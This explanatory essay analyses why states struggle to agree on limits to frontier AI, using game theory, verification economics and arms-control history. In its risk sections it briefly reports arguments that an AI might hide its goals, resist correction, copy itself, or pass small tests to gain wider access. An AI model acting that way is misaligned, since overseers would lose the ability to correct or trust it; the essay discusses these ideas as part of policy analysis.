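# Why International Cooperation on Advanced AI Is Hard: Stakes, Margin for Error, Incentives to Defect and Verification

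## What cooperation on AI requires, and the case that it is hard

International cooperation on advanced AI means any arrangement in which states accept common rules for building or using the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from modest measures, such as shared safety standards, to binding limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the most demanding proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training until development can go ahead safely. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work.

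In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival American firms backed him, as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. This support does not settle whether rival states could reach such an agreement and keep it.

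### The technology, its builders and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer makes one in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Engineers often measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Anyone who copies the trained weights has the model, and copying takes seconds, as Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper.

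Most frontier models come from American companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Chinese companies, such as Alibaba. The two countries' governments also dominate world politics, so international limits on AI could plausibly start with a deal between them, with each bringing in its allies. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that coordination would become harder if AI development spread to more places. Koonin thinks it has already spread, to dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions. Both descriptions can be true, since many groups can train a capable model but very few can train the best one. But limits that have to last for years must eventually cover the groups behind the frontier too.

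Many AI problems stay within one country. If a biased hiring system harms job applicants in France, French courts and regulators can deal with it. But in a 2024 article in *Science*, a broad group of experts warned that misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, could lead to large-scale cyber, nuclear or biological disasters. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* says scientists have called for international rules because such disasters would not be confined by geography. Loss of control means that a system acts outside meaningful human control, perhaps copying itself and pursuing aims its makers never intended. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a public cost because it threatens both the developer and the rival. Even a country that supervised its own companies perfectly would still face the risk from companies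 elsewhere.

### Bargains with nobody to enforce them

People within a country can sign a contract and have a court enforce it, but no court or government can do the same for agreements between states. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a higher authority anarchy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that anarchy can leave all states worse off even when they are all content with the status quo, because a policy that benefits a state if others cooperate may be disastrous if they do not. Leaders also cannot bind their successors. But anarchy does not always prevent cooperation, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that it has produced arms control and tariff truces as well as arms races and trade wars.

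Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps to sort these cases. Suppose two states, A and B, have promised to keep their training runs below a certain size. Each can cooperate by keeping to the limit or defect by exceeding it. Defection also includes refusing to join while others limit themselves. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

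| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by exceeding it. If B exceeds the limit, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by exceeding it. A does better by exceeding the limit whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure 100 times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of the prisoners.

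If the payoff for defecting alone falls from 5 to 2, a state that expects cooperation prefers to cooperate (3 against 2), while a state that expects defection still prefers to defect (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after hunters who will eat well if they all stay at their posts but may each run after a rabbit if they doubt the rest. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable here, and which one results depends on how confident each state is that the other will cooperate. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperation earns A 3*p* on average and defection earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A does better to cooperate once *p* exceeds one half. In the original dilemma, cooperation also earns 3*p* but defection earns 4*p* + 1, so A does better to defect whatever the value of *p*.

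The more harm misplaced trust would do, the more confident each side must be that the other will cooperate. If the lone cooperator's payoff in the assurance game is −3 instead of 0, A should cooperate only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will. Jervis thought that this fear of exploitation was the main cause of mistrust between states.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", so a country that pauses alone always loses ground. The formula has no term for an accident that strikes both sides, and the conclusion depends heavily on that omission. If the coefficient is below 1, the formula also implies that two countries advancing in step both gain, so there is no dilemma. Oye calls a situation in which at least one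 party prefers mutual defection "deadlock", and he advised analysts who observe a conflict to suspect deadlock before looking for a tragic failure to cooperate.

Roussel and colleagues include the risk of an accident in their model. Two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states judge the harm from a catastrophe to be small relative to the value of winning, both race. If they judge it to be greater, the game can become one of trust, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. If they judge it to be greater still, both prefer to pause whatever the other does. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern in which neither firm gains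 by changing course alone). In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk the racing equilibrium disappears. Calling the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" therefore assumes something about how dangerous the technology is, or at least how dangerous the players believe it to be.

Purely defensive steps can also create mistrust. Jervis described this as the security dilemma, in which many of the measures a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast it could raid or colonies it could cut off. Similarly, a government that trains a model to find flaws in its own computer networks also gains a tool for finding flaws in everyone else's.

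### The argument for failure

Most critics of a halt to superintelligence attack its feasibility and not its desirability, Roussel and colleagues note. Their case, put in full, has four premises:

1. Advanced AI has very large consequences, both for the state that leads and for the states that fall behind.
2. There is little room for error. A state that misjudges its rival, or discovers cheating late, may be unable to recover.
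3. States and companies can gain by breaking joint commitments or by staying out of them.
4. Other parties cannot easily verify compliance (check that a party is doing what it promised) or enforce it (stop or punish a party that is not).

It supposedly follows from these points that states are unlikely to agree on binding limits to frontier AI, and that any limits they do agree on will be unstable. Koonin bases a similar case on verification, national self-interest and the breadth of AI's benefits.

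The premises do much more work together than apart. Large stakes raise the prize for winning a race, but they also raise the cost of a shared disaster, so on their own they could push states either way. A temptation to cheat is not fatal either, because states meet again and can punish one another later. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the exact condition for the simplest such arrangement, in which everybody cooperates until an alarm reveals a cheat and everybody defects for good afterwards. Cooperation survives if, for every party,

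(1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*.

Here *G* is the immediate gain from cheating (5 − 3 = 2 in the table) and *v* is the value of mutual cooperation over mutual defection (3 − 1 = 2). ψ is the chance that cheating sets off the alarm, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. If detection is certain, a δ of one half is enough to sustain cooperation. If inspectors catch one violation in four, δ has to reach 0.8. Poor verification can thus undo a bargain that patient states would otherwise keep, even without false alarms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether its members can tell who is complying.

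This calculation also assumes that there will be a next round. If a violator could gain a decisive lead, one so large that rivals could no longer catch up or retaliate, the threat of later punishment would lose its force, and the small margin for error would make an otherwise ordinary temptation to defect serious. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might yield a durable monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

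### Impossible, or only harder?

Some people conclude from these premises that cooperation on advanced AI cannot work, while others draw the weaker conclusion that some kinds of agreement are much harder than others.

A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, comes close to the strong conclusion. It argues that Washington and Beijing both mistake AI for a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap, when AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. If this is right, it rules out a treaty modelled on missile counts, but it does not by itself rule out agreements that count chips or that don't rely on counting.

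Theory does not establish the strong conclusion either. *The Tragedy of Productivity* proves that universal defection is the only equilibrium in a single play of a prisoner's dilemma. The paper hypothesizes that the bad outcome persists over repeated play, under real institutions. Earlier versions listed persistence among the theorem's conclusions, which the author has since corrected.

The historical record is mixed, and it favours the weaker conclusion that cooperation is hard but not impossible. *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) describes arms control as the exception when nations compete over weapons, but it also finds many successes without a binding treaty, including some that rested on tacit restraint alone. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general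 intelligence and proposes other models, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. Even Koonin, who is gloomy about any attempt to restrain development worldwide, writes that the constraints he identifies make some approaches futile or counterproductive and leave others more promising, but do not make governance impossible.

### Dafoe's conditions for agreement

A more useful question is what would make an agreement more or less likely. In his 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered six conjectures about when states will cooperate over transformative AI and compared AI with other domains on each.

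| Cooperation is more likely when | How AI looked to Dafoe in 2018 |
|---|---|
| The parties see a strong common interest in a deal and little return on acting alone | Could be favourable, if they come to perceive existential risks from racing and tremendous benefits from cooperating |
| They otherwise trust one another | Could be favourable, given fairly cooperative relations between China and the West |
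| They agree on what compliance consists of | Less favourable than in other domains |
| Compliance is easy to verify, publicly and fast | Less favourable, though creative technical work might help |
| Being cheated carries little risk | Less favourable, though creative technical work might help |
| Other incentives to defect are low | Less favourable |

The risk from being cheated depends partly on breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and when it produces a decisive or irreversible result. A long interval gives the other parties a chance to respond.

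Dafoe's list overlaps with the argument for failure but differs from it in two ways. It includes high stakes as a possible reason to agree, and it adds an obstacle that the four premises leave out, the need for a common idea of compliance. Two governments might sincerely want a limit and still disagree about whether it should apply to the amount of computation used in training, the abilities of the finished model, or the ways people use it. Dafoe still considered an international agency that sets safety standards feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, but he thought a body that would itself control the dangerous technology would be much more difficult.

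Dafoe later expanded on one of these difficulties in *AI Governance*, a 2022 handbook chapter that shares the agenda's main title. He stressed that AI has civilian and military applications that are hard to separate, and that arms control is especially difficult for such dual-use technologies. He also placed security competition between great powers among the hardest dynamics to govern.

Dafoe's remark about China and the West reflects when he wrote it. He was comparing their relations with those in other international arms races, which is an easy standard to meet. AI Frontiers reports that leaders in both the US and Chinese governments have since indicated that they see their countries in an arms race over AI. *The Closing Window* also considers open war between the two, which would rule out even basic diplomacy.

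Common interest, by contrast, may have grown. Roussel and colleagues read expert statements, government actions and opinion surveys as evidence that people now see a greater danger in uncontrolled AI. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors, but a Reuters/Ipsos survey pointed the same way. Neither poll measured the views of the officials who would have to sign an agreement, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

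## The size of the stakes

The very large consequences of advanced AI do not by themselves favour either cooperation or racing, although the argument that cooperation will fail begins from them. If every payoff for states A and B in the earlier tables were a hundred times larger, neither state would choose differently. Their choices depend on how the prize for winning compares with the shared danger and with the harm from losing.

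The model by Roussel and colleagues puts rough numbers on this by measuring the harm from a catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which it sets at 1. Suppose that two rivals are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that each will join the other in a pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value, this threshold falls to 0.8. For a rival to pause while the other races, the threshold is much higher, at about 8.9 in the winner-takes-all case. Rivals are therefore more willing to pause when the shared danger is larger or the prize for winning is smaller.

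### Absolute and relative gains

An absolute gain leaves a country better off than before, and a relative gain leaves it better off than its rival. A cancer drug discovered with AI is an absolute gain even if the rival gets the drug too. The ability to break into the rival's networks is a relative gain, valuable mainly because the rival lacks it.

Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula for two competing firms helps separate the stakes of rivalry from the broader benefits of progress. Progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If, for illustration, α is 10 per cent a year and β is 9 per cent, each firm's profit grows by only 1 per cent when both race, so a joint pause costs each of them one percentage point of growth. A firm that pauses alone loses 9 per cent a year, ten points worse than if it had kept racing. If progress does a rival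 less harm, with β at 1 per cent, pausing alone still costs ten points, but a joint pause costs nine. Even if everybody complies, a joint pause therefore costs much more when progress brings broad benefits than when rivalry is intense. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe nuclear weapons as deep but narrow, because they transformed warfare and little else, and early computers as broad but shallow. They think frontier AI will probably be both deep and broad. They also looked for cases in which great powers refrained from building a potent military technology that had no substitute, and found no clear one.

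### When a shared danger deters nobody

A shared catastrophe gives both sides a reason to hold back only if holding back makes it less likely. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models a race that has already started and finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect either player's decision.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that whoever deploys first causes ruin with probability *q*, that ruin costs each side *D*, and that success gives the first mover *V* and the other side nothing. Going first is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, and letting the rival go first is worth −*qD*. The difference, (1 − *q*)*V*, does not depend on *D*, so each side prefers to go first however bad the ruin would be. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as *D* grows. On this account,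 smaller disasters would not stop the race either, because they leave the prize for going first intact.

Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their states can choose a joint pause that removes the danger, whereas Tan's players can only deploy or watch the rival deploy. Tan recognises this difference and contrasts the result with work by Lisa Abraham and colleagues on the period before a race begins, when cooperation can be stable if misaligned AI would do enough harm. Fear of catastrophe may therefore help diplomacy most before each government decides that the other will never stop.

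Tan also assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage. If the loser kept a reasonable share, going first would be worth less. Tan's own remedies include an agreement to share the prize, along with liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system.

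### Bidding up the risk

Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter *AI Governance* starts from the war of attrition to consider how much risk rivals would accept for a given prize. In this kind of contest, two sides bear growing losses until one gives up and the other takes the prize. In a nuclear crisis or an AI race, those losses can take the form of a growing chance of disaster.

*An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1997) treats this contest as an auction. Each side secretly sets a limit on the losses it will bear. The side with the higher limit wins, and both bear losses equal to the lower limit, since the contest ends when the loser quits.

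In a standard version, each player knows how much it values the prize but knows only that the rival's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Consider a player with valuation *v* who has reached the point at which it plans to quit. If it held out slightly longer, it might outlast a rival whose valuation is slightly above *v*. Among the rivals who could still be in the contest, the density of such rivals is 1/(1 − *v*), so the expected gain is *v*/(1 − *v*) for each small step. In equilibrium this equals the extra cost of that step. If *b*(*v*) is the most that the player will bear, then

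*b*′(*v*) = *v*/(1 − *v*), which gives *b*(*v*) = −*v* − ln(1 − *v*).

Each side pays 1/6 on average across all possible pairs of rivals, which is a third of the prize's average value to a player (1/2). Heller (2026) simulated 50,000 such contests in *The Sealed-Bid War of Attrition*, and the two sides' combined payments averaged 0.337, close to the predicted 1/3.

The fraction depends on how uncertain the players are about each other. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) shows that evenly matched players each pay, on average, half the expected value of the lower of their two valuations. The result is for an all-pay auction, in which each side pays its own bid, but average payments are the same in the war of attrition here. If the valuations are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the lower one averages 1/3, so each player pays 1/6 on average,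 or a third of the average valuation. If both players knew that the valuations lay between 0.9 and 1, each would pay about 0.47 on average, or 49 per cent of the average valuation.

When both players know that the prize is worth exactly *V* to each of them, their combined spending equals its full value on average. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) prove this for the all-pay auction in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. Neither player can settle on a fixed bid, because the rival would bid slightly more, so each picks a bid at random between 0 and *V*, with every amount equally likely. A bid of *x* then wins with probability *x*/*V*, so its expected gain is *V* × *x*/*V* − *x* = 0. Each player spends *V*/2 on average, and the two together spend *V*.

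### From a third of the prize to a 33 per cent chance of war

Dafoe then converted the payment into a risk of nuclear war. He imagined a leader for whom the gain from winning would equal the loss from nuclear war, both measured against the status quo. A one-in-three chance of war would then mean an expected loss of a third of the prize's value, so he reasoned that such a leader should be willing to race up to a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war. He saw some good news in this, since rational rivals would not keep racing at any level of risk.

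The auction only loosely supports the 33 per cent figure. Players pay a third on average, but many would bear more. According to Heller's formula, a player with a valuation of 0.5 will hold out until the cost reaches 0.19, or 39 per cent of what the prize is worth to it. A player with a valuation of 0.9 will hold out until the cost reaches 1.40, which is more than the prize is worth, because it expects the rival to quit much sooner. Krishna and Morgan prove that this limit rises without bound as the valuation approaches the top of the range, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. A nuclear war would also destroy the prize, which the winner of an auction keeps after paying.

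Comparing the gambles directly avoids these problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values a kept agreement at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, and gives 2 as an example of what winning might be worth. This is Dafoe's case on a different scale. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and the race brings catastrophe with probability *p*. If the loser gets *L* when there is no catastrophe, racing is worth (1 − *p*)(2 + *L*)/2. The table shows how much risk a leader would accept, assuming a leader who concedes gets *L* and the rival then wins safely.

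| Value of losing (*L*) | Highest risk at which racing beats a kept agreement | Highest risk at which racing beats conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no worse than the agreement) | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 0% | Any risk short of certainty |

Dafoe's 33 per cent appears again in the top row, but only because that row assumes losing does no harm. As losing gets worse, a reliable agreement becomes more attractive and conceding becomes less attractive. A leader in the middle row who sees a 40 per cent risk would rather keep an agreement than race, but would rather race than concede. This is again an assurance game, in which the leader will cooperate if the rival can be trusted and will otherwise race despite the 40 per cent risk.

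Real leaders may accept higher risks than any of these figures. Dafoe noted that they might be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake, and that they would be facing this contest for the first time. He recalled a joke among economists that the way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also pay their bids, for $10.

### What restraint would cost

Countries also have to weigh what they would give up under an agreement. Koonin argues that this makes AI much harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, whose main use is mass destruction. Limits on AI would mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery, higher crop yields, more accurate weather forecasts and economic growth that compounds from year to year. Oncologists, farmers, programmers and teachers would oppose them, and eventually so would anyone who might benefit from AI in medicine.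 Koonin concludes that no administration could sustain limits on development indefinitely, whatever it had signed. Public hostility to AI in the United States does not change his view, because most of it concerns energy use and applications such as hiring and policing, and he thinks few critics object to American leadership at the frontier.

This is a good argument against banning AI, but a weaker one against a cap on a few frontier training runs. Koonin distinguishes rules for using AI from rules for developing it, and most of the benefits he lists come from use. Under a cap, a hospital could keep reading scans with the models it already has, and a drug company could train a specialised model below the limit. Farmers and teachers would lose future improvements, but people rarely organise to defend a product that does not exist yet. The fiercest opposition would probably come from a smaller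 but very rich group: frontier developers, their investors and their suppliers.

The reply has limits too. A training run that makes a general-purpose model better at hacking may also make it better at chemistry, so a cap would delay some cures, and some patients would die waiting. Training methods also improve, so smaller runs can reach the same ability. To keep up, a cap would have to tighten, and it would eventually restrict ordinary developers as well. Koonin's objection is therefore stronger the longer a limit has to last. He makes an exception for narrow prohibitions, such as one on AI-assisted design of biological weapons, because the legitimate uses are few and the harm could be severe.

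### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws, and attackers can use it to break in. Early access therefore gives an advantage over others, and a government without it has a reason to want its own model.

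The restriction was brief. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This supports part of the reply to Koonin, since a developer can restrict a dangerous use while leaving most others open. But Anthropic had already built the capability. Under a cap on training, Anthropic and the United States would have had to give up the defensive benefits as well.

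### Disagreement about the danger

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk, and there is no agreed figure. Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15 per cent for the risk of catastrophe from racing is a judgement based partly on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of those researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. Median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 per cent. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys involve a great deal of uncertainty.

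Disagreement about the risk can block a deal even between governments that want the same things. For two leaders in the middle row of the table, racing beats an agreement at any risk below 20 per cent. If one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 25, the first will race and the second will want a treaty. Better inspections would not persuade the first leader, who would rather race even if the rival were certain to comply.

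Warnings may not help either, because they come from interested parties. Fudenberg and Koh report that when the heads of leading American AI firms called for a slowdown in 2026, critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A government that is behind could likewise suspect that a proposal from the leading government would mainly protect its lead. Dafoe adds that organisations tend to see their own conduct as safer than everyone else's. Each side may then think the other is the reckless one and take more risks in response.

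People who expect catastrophe start from how developers build AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that engineers grow a model through training and do not write its goals line by line. Good behaviour during training therefore does not show what the model would pursue once it had more options. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference, which is called instrumental convergence. A system more capable than its overseers, with slightly wrong goals, would have a reason to hide them and to resist correction. The argument does not depend on malice or any particular mistake, and the failure it predicts could be irreversible. Its weakness is that it concerns systems far more capable than any that researchers have been able to study.

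The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that AI models will also change little until institutions learn to use them, and that institutions adopt them slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, since even a capable system can do only what people give it access to do. People can limit that access, monitor the system and build in ways to shut it off. They argue that a system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They favour making society more resilient, and warn that trying to confine AI to a few hands would concentrate power.

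Recent rapid progress in AI does not refute an argument based on how slowly institutions change. Hacking is a harder case for that argument, because an attacker with a capable model does not have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise. Another hard case is a system that understands its instructions perfectly but might pass small tests to gain access to larger things.

Neither view gives a state much reason to race. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the first country to train a better model gains little until its firms and armed forces learn to use it, and rivals can catch up in the meantime. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the country that wins the race gains nothing, because its people die along with everyone else. The hardest government to bring into an agreement would be one that combines parts of both views, believing that superintelligence would bring enormous power and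 that its own engineers can control it.

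## The margin for error

A government may be right to trust its own engineers to control superintelligence, but engineers elsewhere may fail to. How much this matters depends on two margins for error. The technical margin is how many failures, such as accidents or escaped models, the world can absorb before the harm becomes irreversible. The compliance margin is how much rule-breaking an agreement can absorb before it fails. States could follow an agreement perfectly and still suffer a disaster if they had set its limit too high, or break it repeatedly without harm if the limit were far below the dangerous level.

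### Five developers over ten years

A small risk adds up when several developers run it every year. If each of five developers has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). To reduce that ten-year risk to 1 per cent, each developer would have to cut its yearly risk to about one in 5,000.

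Real developers' risks are not independent, because almost all modern AI systems use the same set of machine learning algorithms, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out. A flaw in one system may therefore be present in all of them. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that current methods carry no risk of an irreversible accident, and a one in ten chance that they give every developer a 10 per cent risk each year. Each developer's yearly risk still averages 1 per cent at the start, but the ten-year risk with five developers falls from 40 per cent to about 10, because all the accidents occur in the one-in-ten case. An agreement that cut the number of developers from five to one would reduce the ten-year risk from 40 per cent to 10 if the risks were independent, but only from 10 per cent to 6.5 if the danger lay in the shared methods. In the second case, changing the methods matters more.

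The independence assumption also leaves out competition. Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* warns that a high-stakes race can push the parties to cut corners on safety. If pressure from rivals doubled each developer's yearly risk to 2 per cent, the ten-year risk in the original example would rise to 64 per cent. The true figure could therefore be well below or well above 40 per cent, even if each developer's risk in isolation were known. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual risk.

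### Total effort, weakest links and restraint

In this example, one failure is enough to harm everyone, but that isn't true of every international problem. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods, which benefit all countries whether or not they helped provide them. Three of his categories differ greatly in how much noncompliance they can tolerate. The table adds AI examples to his scheme.

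| The outcome depends on | Barrett's examples | A possible AI example | If one country does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software | The loss is roughly proportional to that country's share |
| The weakest participant | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Protecting the weights of a dangerous model that several countries hold | It can undo everyone else's work |
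| Mutual restraint | Bans on nuclear tests, non-use of nuclear weapons | Staying below a limit on training runs | The damage depends on what it builds and how others respond |

In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much, but that the world can eradicate polio only if every country takes part.

AI Impacts (2016), a research group's blog, applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligence. It classed the technical problem of making such a system safe as one that a single good effort could solve, much as one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. It classed the temptation to seize the benefits as a problem of mutual restraint. The first classification is too hopeful on its own. One laboratory may be enough to discover a safety method, but the method prevents accidents only where developers use it,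 so the world's safety depends on the least careful laboratory.

As with other forms of restraint, a country may gain by exceeding a cap on frontier training while others keep to it. If a single model could cause a catastrophe, one violator could also undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, as in a weakest-link problem. If the harm instead grew with the number of systems in use, as it might with automated fraud, the problem would be closer to one of total effort, and an agreement could tolerate a few violators.

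An agreement can also remain legally in force after it has failed in substance. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett gave the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which entered into force without the United States. Barrett expected that without American participation, the protocol would not materially reduce the concentration of these gases in the atmosphere.

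### How much cheating an agreement can absorb

One way to leave a margin for error is to set the agreed limit well below the dangerous level. If states capped training runs at a tenth of the compute that would be dangerous, a member that used twice the permitted amount would still be at only a fifth of the dangerous level. But this buffer shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a tenfold buffer would last a little over three years. States could start with a larger buffer, but they would give up more of AI's benefits and have more reason to cheat.

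The compliance margin also depends on how members respond to a suspected violation. Under the simple arrangement described earlier, in which everybody defects for good after the first alarm, there is no margin. If inspectors raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, the agreement would have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, even if nobody cheated. Forgiving one alarm would raise this to 91 per cent, but it would also let a cheat violate the agreement once without consequence. Whether members can tolerate that depends largely on breakout time.

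Some violations will be honest mistakes. Anthropic runs automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left these filters off for a large set of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. If a company can break its own safety rule for eleven months, governments should expect similar lapses under a treaty and would have to distinguish them from cheating.

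### The most optimistic developer decides

Things can also go wrong when nobody is cheating or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects the whole group. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic member, and the group acts more often than it should.

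Suppose that publishing the weights of a certain model would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one will make this mistake is 58 per cent, and nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published. Requiring a majority of the five to favour publication would reduce the chance of a mistake to 3 per cent.

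Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some degree, for example by voting or by treating others' restraint as evidence. But a majority can be wrong, and giving every member a veto would create the opposite problem by letting the most pessimistic member decide. The unilateralist's curse is weaker when developers see the same evidence and tend to make the same errors, although a vote then helps less too. Still, the curse gives states a reason to make some decisions jointly even if they trust each other's motives completely.

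### A disaster with an unknown trigger

The examples so far take the level of danger as given. In practice, states would have to decide how much restraint is enough without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave in this situation.

They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum, normally €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

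Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per member. The other half knew only that it was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after they had paid. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 averted the disaster. Of the 20 that did not, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of averting it. The other four reduced the probability of disaster slightly, to between 80 and 93 per cent, but none of them averted it.

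Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20. This made no significant difference, but knowing the threshold did. When the loss was fixed, groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than groups with a known one (166 chips against 152 on average) but bought about half as many chips (77 against 151).

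Uncertainty about the threshold turns a game of trust into a prisoner's dilemma because one chip then changes the risk only slightly. Suppose first that the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine members have bought 135 chips between them. If the tenth buys 14 instead of 15, she saves 95 cents, the price of a chip less her own return on it, but loses €15, so it is in her interest to buy the last chip. Now suppose that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, so that the group needs 200 chips to be safe. A member who buys 19 instead of 20 still saves 95 cents, but she raises the probability of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs her 15 cents on average. The missing chip costs the ten members €2 in total, counting the returns they lose, but she bears only a tenth of that. Everyone can reason the same way about each of the expensive chips, so the group falls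 well short of 200.

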